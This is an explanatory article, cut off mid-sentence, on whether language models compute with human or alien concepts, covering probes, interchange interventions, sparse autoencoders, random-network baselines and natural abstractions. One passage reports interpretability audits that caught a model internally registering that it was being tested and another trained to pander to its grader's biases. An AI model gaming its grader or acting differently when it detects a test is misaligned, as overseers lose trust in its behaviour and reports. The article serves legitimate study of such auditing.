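# Do language models think in human concepts or alien ones?

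## What does it mean for a language model to use a human variable or an alien one?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeatedly picking a piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the model's billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, by nudging them over an enormous amount of text towards values that predict better. Developers can inspect every number in the model, but the numbers aren't labelled, so what the model computes between reading the text and making a prediction isn't known in advance. It might compute quantities that people also use, such as whether a city is in Texas, or quantities that have no counterpart in human thought.

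### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. At first the list reflects only the token and its position, so "bank" starts out the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running list, one per token, is called the residual stream. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a memory that all the layers share. After the last layer, a single fixed matrix turns it into scores for the next token. Any number or list of numbers that the network computes along the way is called an activation.

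Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between tokens. It computes a "query" from the current token's stream and a "key" from each earlier one, and where the two match well, it copies information from the earlier token to the current one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of "bank", which the nearby words "water", "mud" and "fish" shift towards the riverbank meaning. The feed-forward part then works on one token at a time. It expands the list into a longer one, suppresses the entries that fall below a threshold, and compresses the result back to the original size. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, a hidden unit whose activation is a single number. In an idealised network, one neuron might respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, and one large weight from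 it to "in San Francisco" would store the fact that the bridge is there.

In real networks, researchers use the word feature for a pattern in the activations that stands for one property of the input or of the planned output. They usually assume that a feature is a direction in the space of activations. A feature can then spread over many neurons, and a layer can hold more features than it has neurons as long as their directions overlap only slightly. For some years this led researchers to treat single neurons as mostly unreadable and to rely on sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. That judgement of neurons now seems too harsh, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description as the autoencoders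 do.

A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out one computation. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* quotes an example from image recognition by Chris Olah and colleagues, in which features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue feed into one for a dog's head. Language models have circuits too. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan and, some lines later, reaches "Michael" again. An early attention head has marked "Jordan" as the token that follows "Michael". At the second "Michael", a later head finds the token with that mark, "Jordan", and raises its probability. The same circuit completes repeated strings of random tokens, so it contains a general procedure rather than a stored fact about basketball.

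### Latent variables

Someone who reads "Great, the keys to the Dallas office have vanished again" can better predict what comes next if they know that "keys" is plural (the next sentence will probably say "they"), that the scene is in Texas, and that the speaker is annoyed despite saying "Great". Each of these is a latent variable, a quantity that is absent from the text but helps to explain or predict it. The term comes from statistics, and *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the standard example of a die with an unknown bias. We can see the rolls but not the bias, and once we know the bias, the earlier rolls give no further help in predicting the later ones.

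Language models contain counterparts of many such variables. *Verbalizable Representations* lists some that researchers have found, including a word's part of speech, a line's length in characters, and psychological states such as desperation and awareness of being tested. As for the speaker's mood, Anthropic's researchers reported in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in April 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of emotion concepts causally influence what the model writes.

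"Use" needs pinning down, because an activation might correlate with plurality while the rest of the network ignores it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For plurality they come to this:

- An observer can read off from the activations whether the noun is plural.
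- Removing that information makes the model worse at the task, for instance at choosing between "have" and "has".
- Writing the plural pattern into a sentence about a single key makes the model more likely to treat the key as plural.

Here, a model uses a variable when some pattern in its activations meets all three conditions. The last is needed because a pattern represents plurality only if it can be wrong about it.

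A model's predictions alone do not reveal which variables it uses. Wentworth and Lorell start from this problem, which they trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Two agents can agree on every prediction and still use completely different internal variables. For example, one forecaster of die rolls can keep a running estimate of the die's bias, while another keeps the full record of past rolls and forecasts just as well. Fluent, human-sounding text is therefore weak evidence that a model uses human concepts. Knowing that a model computes with features does not help either. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that a network could combine features just as the standard theory supposes, even if many of them matched nothing a person would recognise.

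### Three things that "alien" can mean

When someone asks Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, a representation of France becomes active inside the model, though the word "France" is in neither the question nor the answer. When Anthropic's researchers replaced it with a representation of China, the answer changed to match, as Scott Alexander recounts in *The Story So Far* (2026). Nothing about this process is alien, since a person would also think of France before naming the currency, and there is only one intermediate step to follow. A model could differ by using other variables, another algorithm or far more steps, and people have called all three differences "alien".

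A model can use **unfamiliar variables**, which are quantities that people lack. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the company's model developed a dedicated concept for broken Unicode, the garbage characters that appear when software decodes text wrongly. Few people have that concept, but it is a mild example because it can be explained in one clause.

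**An unfamiliar algorithm.** The model uses quantities that people know but combines them in a way that people would not. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which is clock arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours: 55 + 71 makes 126, which wraps round to 13. A person adds and then subtracts 113. The network, in the account that Beckmann and Queloz give, turns each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number that sets how fast the angle winds round the circle. It holds the angle as a sine and a cosine, and adds two angles *x* and *y* with school trigonometry:

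cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

(and the matching formula for the sine). The sum wraps round automatically because a full turn leads back to the start. On a single slow circle, 12 and 14 would score nearly as well as 13, so the network runs the calculation at five values of *k* at once, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. All of this maths is in school textbooks, though hardly anybody would use it to add numbers.

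**Too many steps.** Each variable and step is familiar, but there are too many for anyone to follow. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, describes Olah's hope of translating a neural network back into code that people can read. Olah accepted that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel now has some 40 million lines. Reading them at one line a second without a break would take about fifteen months, and the reader would forget the early lines long before finishing.

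Evidence about one of these claims is little help in judging the others. If researchers find plurality inside a model, the model shares that variable with people, but it may still combine plurality with other things in a strange way, or in ten thousand places. A new word can make an unfamiliar variable understandable, and a good lesson can do the same for an unfamiliar algorithm. Neither helps when the computation is too long to follow, so people would need summaries or help from machines. The line between variables and algorithms is blurry because an algorithm's intermediate results are also variables. If nobody had invented the sine, the clock-arithmetic network would count as using a variable that people lack.

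Writers on the subject do not always say whether they mean that a model's variables are alien or that its algorithms are. Beckmann and Queloz argue that models form features that work much like human concepts, but conclude that models reach understanding in a "fundamentally alien way" because they run several mechanisms in parallel. These views are consistent, since Beckmann and Queloz hold that the algorithms are strange but deny that the variables mostly are.

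### Not yet understood and not understandable

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use sets to draw a further distinction among unfamiliar variables. Let C_M be the machine's concepts and C_H the human interpreter's. The overlap, C_M ∩ C_H, contains the concepts they share and can use to communicate. The remainder, C_M \ C_H, contains the machine's concepts that the human lacks. A smaller set within the remainder, C_A, contains the alien concepts, which are variables that matter to the model's computation and that people could not understand even with a good explanation.

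Everything in the remainder is unfamiliar, but only part of it, possibly none, is alien. Broken Unicode is unfamiliar to most people but plainly not alien. Probability was unfamiliar to everyone in 1500, and schoolchildren now learn it. John Hewitt and colleagues argue in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that existing human languages can't adequately describe what models compute and that people need new words for it. This is a claim about unfamiliar concepts, because new words would be of no use if the concepts were alien.

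The two labels also need different evidence. One good explanation is enough to show that a concept is not alien, but no number of failed attempts shows that it is, because the next attempt might succeed. Interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks) is a young field, and many of its attempts have failed. Whether a concept counts as alien also depends on who is trying to understand it and with what help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that the best explanation is relative to the concepts an interpreter starts with, which differ between a chess grandmaster and a novice. They conjecture that people could understand everything important in such a system, given ample time, memory devices and other cognitive tools. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and leave it for others to prove. Without that time and help, much of ordinary mathematics would count as alien to most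 people.

The scheme sorts concepts, so it doesn't cover algorithms or length. Every concept in the clock-arithmetic network is in the overlap, but researchers still had to work to find out what the network was doing.

### What hangs on the answer

Reading a model's reasoning requires translating its concepts into human ones. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that in Anthropic's tests, "fake" and "fictional" were sometimes active inside a model that had recognised a test, and "reward" and "bias" were active inside a model that its developers had trained to pander to the biases of its grading system. Auditors could catch these because English has words for them. Correcting a model by editing its activations requires the same translation, because the editor has to find the variable first. Giving a model goals requires translation in the other direction, since an instruction to protect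 people works as intended only if something inside the model matches "people". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth (2024) describes the extreme case, in which no human concept translates faithfully. Models then couldn't reliably follow instructions, interpretability would find weak correlations at best, and an AI that aimed to keep humans around would keep whatever its own category happened to cover. Translation can also work in one direction and fail in the other. A model that had every human concept and a thousand alien ones could follow instructions well while much of its reasoning stayed unreadable.

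Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects most human concepts to translate into a model's. He bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds tend to settle on the same summaries of the world, and he puts perhaps 10–20% on being basically wrong about this. According to Hubinger, Olah expected models' concepts to become clearer as models approached roughly human ability, then to become alien but stay crisp as models surpassed it. Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, expects a strong predictor to learn how people classify things, including their mistakes, because this helps it predict what they write. He expects the model's own best guess about the world, however, to drift away from human terms.

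Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is the best-known pessimist, wrote that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His reply to Wentworth's post is milder. The two hardly disagree about electrons, since Yudkowsky would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about them inside an AI. He expects the large differences to be in concepts whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works, such as "easy to understand", and he counts human values among them.

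## How can one tell which variables a model uses?

A researcher who suspects that a language model tracks whether a noun is plural usually starts by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the noun is singular or plural. A successful probe meets only the first of the three conditions for a model to use a variable, which is that an observer can read it out. Testing the other two requires interventions, in which the researcher changes the activations during a run and observes the effect on the output.

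### Reading a variable out

Let *h* be the list of activations for one token. A linear probe computes

*p* = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

The matrix *A* has one row for each possible answer. Each row assigns a weight to every activation, so multiplying it by *h* gives a score for that answer. The numbers in *b* shift the scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Training adjusts *A* and *b* using tokens with known answers and leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe then does well on new sentences, singular and plural nouns lie on different sides of a flat boundary in the space of activations.

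A probe's high accuracy can mislead, because the probe itself learns. If the activations differ between inputs, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success could come from this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

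| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and is almost as good at the meaningless one. The control can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 to 26.0). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that low selectivity only leaves open whether the probe has exploited something else. It doesn't prove that a variable is missing.

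Random tags are an imperfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that got 74.48% of them right, which should mean the probe is unselective, but the paper's other experiments suggested that it was selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on a random task must come from the probe alone. Each random tag depends on the word it belongs to, and the model's activations encode which word that is, so the model provides some of the information the probe needs.

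It seems better to design the control to test for a particular shortcut, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does. Its probes use states from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer, to predict whether copying a state into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with early states, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

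Even a well-controlled probe only shows that a variable can be read out from a model's activations, not that the model uses it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a simple network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* where a probe finds information that does not affect the output. Large models probably carry a lot of this unused information, if only because the residual stream passes so much of the input along.

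### Moving a variable from one run to another

The simplest intervention forces an activation to a chosen value. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example with a tiny network that takes two truth values and outputs a positive number for "true" or a negative one for "false". On the input (false, true), one hidden activation is −0.34 and the output is −1.2, or "false". Forcing that activation to 1.34 changes the output to 0.48, or "true". This shows that the activation affects the answer, but not what it represents, and a large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction will affect its output.

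An interchange intervention replaces a value inside a network with the value from another run of the same network, so that a hypothesis about what the value means yields an exact prediction. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two and then the third, as a person might, and stores *S* = *a* + *b* at some location *L*. Given (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. Given (4, 5, 6), it should have *S* = 9 at *L*. To test the hypothesis, we copy the value at *L* from the second run into the first and let the first run continue. If *L* holds *S*, the network will add 9 and 3 and output 12 instead of 6.

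One success proves little, and this pair of inputs is a poor place to stop. All three numbers go up by 3 between the runs, so any two of them would give 12. A different donor run, (2, 4, 7), separates the hypotheses:

| What *L* holds | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying from (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 7 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 9 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 11 |
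| *b* + *c* | 12 | 12 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 13 |

This is why the definition of causal abstraction covers every pair of inputs. The algorithm "add *a* and *b*, then add *c*" is a causal abstraction of the network if its variables can be matched to locations in the network so that the same swap always has the same effect on both. For *S*, this means that for all inputs *x* and *x*′,

algorithm(*x*, with *S* from *x*′) = network(*x*, with *L* from *x*′)

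and the location that stores *c* has to pass the same test. Real networks rarely pass on every pair, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps on which the two sides agree. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that the framework also covers many other techniques, including deleting activations and steering a model by adding to them.

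An abstraction can leave out detail. A location that held *a* and *b* separately, without adding them, would therefore pass every test for *S*, because moving both numbers also moves their sum. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately, so the network had not begun to add. By layer 11, they could swap only the full sum. Yet the hypothesis that a layer holds the full sum scored perfectly at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model because it specifies no intermediate steps.

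In the layers between, *a* + *b* fitted better than the other two partial sums, which Pîslar and colleagues attribute to the model being unable to see *c* while it processes *b*. But even *a* + *b* explained only some of the swaps. The researchers don't think one can tell from a 70% success rate alone whether an explanation is mostly right or completely misleading, so they assign different inputs to different algorithms and leave the rest unexplained. In a similar experiment with logical formulas, no single algorithm explained more than half of the inputs without error, but one combination explained 75%. The human method of addition is thus a fair approximation of how the addition network works, but not an exact description of its middle layers.

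Interchange interventions also work on language. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of "every", "some" and "not". A network based on BERT, a language model from Google, got 88% right, and the interventions showed that it partly followed the tree-shaped logic that generated the answers. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

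A variable seldom sits in one neuron, so the researcher has to search for it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of addition in Llama, describes the usual method, distributed alignment search. It looks for a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix *R*, and swaps only the part of the activations that lies along them:

*h*_new = *h* + *RR*ᵀ(*h*′ − *h*)

Here *h* comes from the original run and *h*′ from the donor. Training keeps the network fixed and adjusts *R* until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. As with probes, a search trained on the right answers may partly learn the task itself.

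### Proposing features without labels

Every test so far starts from a variable that the researcher already has in mind. Such tests can confirm that a model uses a human variable, but they will not find an unfamiliar one, because researchers cannot label examples of a concept they don't have.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes a list of activations *x*, converts it into a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds *x* from that:

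*z* = *f*(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

The function *f* sets weak entries to zero. Each column of *W*_dec is a direction in the space of activations, and each entry of *z* is the amount of that direction to add. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ|*z*ᵢ|

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once, with *λ* setting the balance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, and allowed between 80 and 320 features to be active at a time. After training, a person, or more often another language model, reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a description. Early work found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. The descriptions are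 hypotheses that interventions can test.

The method assumes that a model's activations are sums of fixed directions, each scaled up or down, and that only a few directions are active at any moment. The clock-arithmetic network fits the first assumption poorly because it stores a number as an angle, which takes two directions that mean little separately. A quantity that is always present to some degree, such as the position in a line, fits the second poorly. When an assumption fails, the autoencoder still returns a list of features and doesn't indicate the failure.

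Korznikov and colleagues also tested what happens when both assumptions hold. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about twenty active at a time and some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most common. So a good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, and this method is most likely to miss concepts that a model uses rarely.

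### Concepts in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in research on neural networks. If a method finds a concept in a network with random weights, then finding the same concept in a trained network with that method proves little.

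One experiment trained linear probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT. The probes did well above chance at every layer. But when the experiment used the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the real model was reliably better than the copies, although the later layers were starting to do better. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were clearly better than the copies. Training made a clearer difference for geography. In Pythia-160m, a small open language model, a probe could predict much of the variation in places' latitude and longitude from the token embeddings alone (*R*² about 0.45, where 1 is perfect). With random layers, *R*² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer, while with trained layers it ended clearly above 0.38.

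Probes can predict a review's sentiment even from a network with random weights. A review that contains "dreadful" is probably negative, and random layers scramble the input without destroying it, so a probe can still detect the word. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model worked out the sentiment. To tell which variables a model has *learned*, one has to compare the probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on random ones, and many published probe results don't include this comparison.

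Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model described the features and then used the descriptions to predict where each feature would be active. In many settings these predictions scored similarly for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. But features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to more varied tokens in later layers. An autoencoder that finds a feature for the word "bank" in a random network has described that network correctly, but the score doesn't measure whether the feature is abstract enough to be interesting.

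Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They made its directions stay close to random starting points, or fixed other parts of it at random. These versions nearly matched normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. This weakens the scores as evidence of learning, but the least restricted version only had to keep each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which lets the direction tilt by up to 37 degrees. A direction that tilts that far towards a real feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, so this version could still learn.

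The obvious reply is to run the comparison every time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a simple test. Apply the method to *B* randomised networks as well as the real one, and compute

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If none of twenty random networks does as well as the trained one, *p* is 1/21, or just under 0.05. One can also randomise only the later layers and keep the token embeddings, as in the geography experiment, to separate what the layers compute from the information already in the embeddings. These tests take little compute and deal fairly well with false discoveries, but they can't show that a genuine discovery is the only one available.

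### Several explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build this from simpler steps, such as "at least one is true, and not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tested two candidate algorithms and found that both matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, each at more than one location. They also searched for parts of the network that could compute "exclusive or" alone, and found many, each with several valid interpretations.

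*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of how two explanations can fit the same behaviour. A network copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, into two places, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Deleting either copy leaves the output correct, because the other remains. Someone who looks for the smallest part that reproduces the behaviour will therefore find two answers and no reason to prefer either. A better experiment is to set either copy to 1 when *X* is 0. This changes the output to 1 whichever copy is set, so the correct explanation has to include both. Richer interventions also help in larger networks, but there nobody knows in advance which ones will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

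How much this matters depends on the purpose. For steering a model, any explanation that predicts the effects of interventions may be good enough, and Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view with some sympathy. The view is less helpful for deciding whether models think in human or alien concepts. If an explanation in familiar terms fits a network perfectly, another in unfamiliar terms may fit it perfectly too, so the success of one is no evidence against the other. Both sets of variables may also meet the three conditions for being used by the model (a variable can be read out, removing it hurts performance, and writing it in changes the output).

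Distributed alignment search looks for variables along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the mapping between activations and variables can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that solves the same task. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations in each layer and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activations that produce it. Roughly, a complicated enough mapping can then identify the input from a layer's activations, calculate the algorithm's variable itself, and put back whatever activations will produce the required output.

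Their experiments reached the same result with networks that couldn't do the task. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm under test has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm matched untrained, randomly initialised models on 100% of swaps.

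Restricting the mapping helps. With linear mappings, the match came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it rose roughly in step with the model's skill at the task, as a sensible measure should. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings, and these sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too learned some of the task. Linear mappings could also miss a variable that a model stores along a curve, whether or not the variable is familiar.

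Testing an explanation on new cases is a stronger check. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Ordinary test sentences had not exposed the problem because they reused the same names. If a model is supposed to track the order of two people, the explanation should hold for any two people. If it holds only for Juana and Kristi, the mapping has probably memorised its examples. This test is more persuasive than a rule about the shape of the mapping because it doesn't depend on assumptions about how models store information. It can rule out an explanation that relies on memorised examples, but it may not distinguish between two good explanations.

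### Easy variables stand out

A variable that a model uses may be hard to notice even with a sound method. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two facts about a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of a particular digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each fact determined one output. Yet the easy fact accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer's activations. A plot of the two largest patterns of variation showed two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy digit, and hardly a trace of the hard fact.

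Part of the reason is that networks learn easy things first. Teaching the hard fact first narrowed the gap, but the easy one still left a stronger trace. Another reason is that a hard fact can be computed in more ways, so its traces are more scattered. Frequency also mattered, and a feature present in 10% of the examples left a weaker trace than an equally difficult one present in half of them. The pattern held across several kinds of network, including transformers, although some combinations of settings weakened or reversed it.

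A researcher who starts with the strongest patterns will therefore tend to find the variables that are easy for the network to compute, and may conclude that it uses no others. These variables probably overlap with the ones people already understand, since plurality is both familiar and easy to compute from text. The overlap is only partial, though. Irony is hard to compute despite being familiar, and most people don't know about broken Unicode, which is easy to detect. Probes are biased towards human concepts more directly, because people have to supply the labels. A probe for the hard fact would have found it in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, but only if somebody had thought to test whether the sum of those four digits was odd.

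## Why might models learn the same variables as people?

Even many successful probes wouldn't show that most of a model's variables are human ones, so it helps to know which result to expect. There are three main reasons to expect human variables. People used them to write the training text, good predictors may all tend to summarize the world in the same way, and separately trained networks resemble one another.

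### Predicting what people wrote

Someone who writes "the keys to the office have vanished" picks "have" because they are thinking of more than one key. A model that has to predict the word after "office" does better if it recovers that fact, so training rewards it for representing plurality. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, turned this idea into a theorem about an idealised model of text. Let *x* be the text so far, *y* the next token and *c* a full list of concept values, such as "plural, in Texas, annoyed". Each concept has a finite number of possible values, and the concepts can depend on one another in any way. The idealised model is

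*p*(*x*, *y*) = Σ_c *p*(*x* | *c*) *p*(*y* | *c*) *p*(*c*)

The concepts generate both the context and the next token, and the context helps predict the next token only through the information it gives about the concepts.

A language model reaches its predictions differently. It turns the context into a list of numbers *f*(*x*), the final state of the residual stream, and multiplies this by a fixed list *g*(*y*) for each token to get a score. Therefore

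log *p*(*y* | *x*) = *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) − (a term that is the same for every *y*)

For the idealised text, the rules of probability also give, for any *c*,

log *p*(*y* | *x*) = log *p*(*y* | *c*) + log *p*(*c* | *x*) − log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*)

If the model has learned to predict perfectly, the two right-hand sides are equal. Liu and colleagues average the second over the concepts that tend to go with each token, then subtract the equation for one reference token from the equations for the others. The unknown shared term cancels, which leaves a set of linear equations for *f*(*x*). If the contribution of the last term is negligible, the solution is

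*f*(*x*) ≈ *A* [log *p*(*c* = *c*ᵢ | *x*)]ᵢ + *b*

The brackets hold one entry for every possible combination of concept values. Each entry is a log-posterior, the logarithm of that combination's probability given the text so far. Each number in the representation is then a weighted sum of these log-posteriors plus a constant. The weights come from *A* and the constant from *b*, and both are the same for every context.

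This would explain why linear probes work so well, and why researchers can often change one concept by adding a fixed direction to the activations. It would also supply some of the justification for linear mappings that Sutter and colleagues lacked, though only at the last layer, which is the one the theorem describes. The theorem needs several assumptions besides the model of text:

- Training has succeeded completely, so the model's probabilities are the true ones.
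- The lists *g*(*y*) vary enough between tokens for the linear equations to have a unique solution.
- The context and the next token together leave almost no doubt about any concept.
- The tokens in the equations differ very little in what they reveal about the concepts, and swapping one for another in a given context doesn't change the log-posteriors much.

Liu and colleagues describe their conditions as mild. The second condition probably is, because randomly initialised weights almost never line up exactly. The third fails for a variable like the writer's mood whenever the text leaves it unclear. The last looks harder to satisfy than they suggest. The proof needs one more token than the representation has numbers, so a large model would need thousands of tokens that are nearly interchangeable as evidence, but even "has" and "have" give very different evidence about whether the subject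 is plural.

The experiments give the theorem some support. On artificial data from random networks of yes-or-no concepts, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately when there were more observed variables, as the theorem predicts. Liu and colleagues also tested real models, including Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1, using 27 binary concepts and pairs of texts that differ in only one of them, as "king" and "queen" differ in gender. The direction from one member of a pair to the other matched the linear classifier's direction for the same concept, and mostly did not match the directions for other concepts. This is a weak test because the classifiers were trained on the same pairs, and a classifier that separates two groups of points usually points from one group to the other.

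### Separating the concepts again

Even if the theorem holds, recovering the concepts from the representation is difficult. Twenty-seven yes-or-no concepts have 2²⁷ combinations, about 134 million, and the matrix *A* compresses their log-posteriors into a few thousand numbers. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) derive a more manageable version in which the representation mixes the log-posteriors of the individual concepts. The same 27 concepts then contribute 54 entries, one for each "yes" and each "no". This version requires the context to determine almost every concept without the next token.

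Their method is meant to undo the mixing without labels, but the problem has no unique answer. If three concepts contribute to two numbers, many different sets of concept values give the same two numbers. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that only a few concepts are active in any one context. Sparse autoencoders rely on a similar assumption and push most of their features to zero. Pushing a log-posterior to zero would make the concept's probability one, so the new method pushes the probabilities towards zero instead. In the 2025 experiments, the average correlation between a concept's probability and the best-matching feature was below 0.8 for each of four kinds of autoencoder, where 1 would be perfect. Liu and colleagues report that their method works better than sparse autoencoders on Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, but they warn that several sparse solutions can fit equally well and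 that some may capture noise.

Neither theorem shows that the variables behind the text are human ones. *Concept Component Analysis* defines a concept as a variable whose values are all attributes that people can interpret, such as tense or topic, but the algebra does not depend on their being interpretable. Training text also includes server logs, price tables and DNA sequences, which people collected but did not write. If an unidentified fault in a memory chip leaves a pattern in the logs, the same argument would imply that the model represents the fault. The theorems are about recovering whatever generated the text, so they lead to human variables only on the assumption that people's concepts generated it.

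For text that people did compose, the relevant variable is often what the writer believed. In Gao's example, someone who can't tell a fake tree from a real one will write "tree" in both cases, so what they would call a tree is more useful for predicting their words than which trees are real. Gao expects the model's own best guess about what is there to drift from human terms, and to drift further as models become superhuman. The need to predict people is therefore a good reason to expect human variables in a model, but it doesn't show that the model has no others.

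### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect models and people to share variables even when people didn't write the training data. Wentworth divides it into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that most physical systems have short summaries containing nearly everything relevant to events far away. A flask of gas has too many molecules to list, but someone across the room needs only a few numbers, such as the gas's temperature, to predict how it will affect them. The second, human compatibility, is that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds, including neural networks, learn roughly the same summaries. Some of these claims could be true without the others. For instance, networks could converge on good summaries that people had missed.

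Wentworth and Lorell make the idea of a shared summary precise with what they call natural latents. Suppose we flip a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times and split the flips into two halves. If the first half has 700 heads, we should expect about 700 in the second. As with the biased die, though, knowing the bias makes the halves independent, a condition that Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. We can also estimate the bias from either half alone, usually to within three percentage points, which approximately satisfies the other condition, redundancy. In symbols, for a latent variable Λ and two observations *X*₁ and *X*₂:

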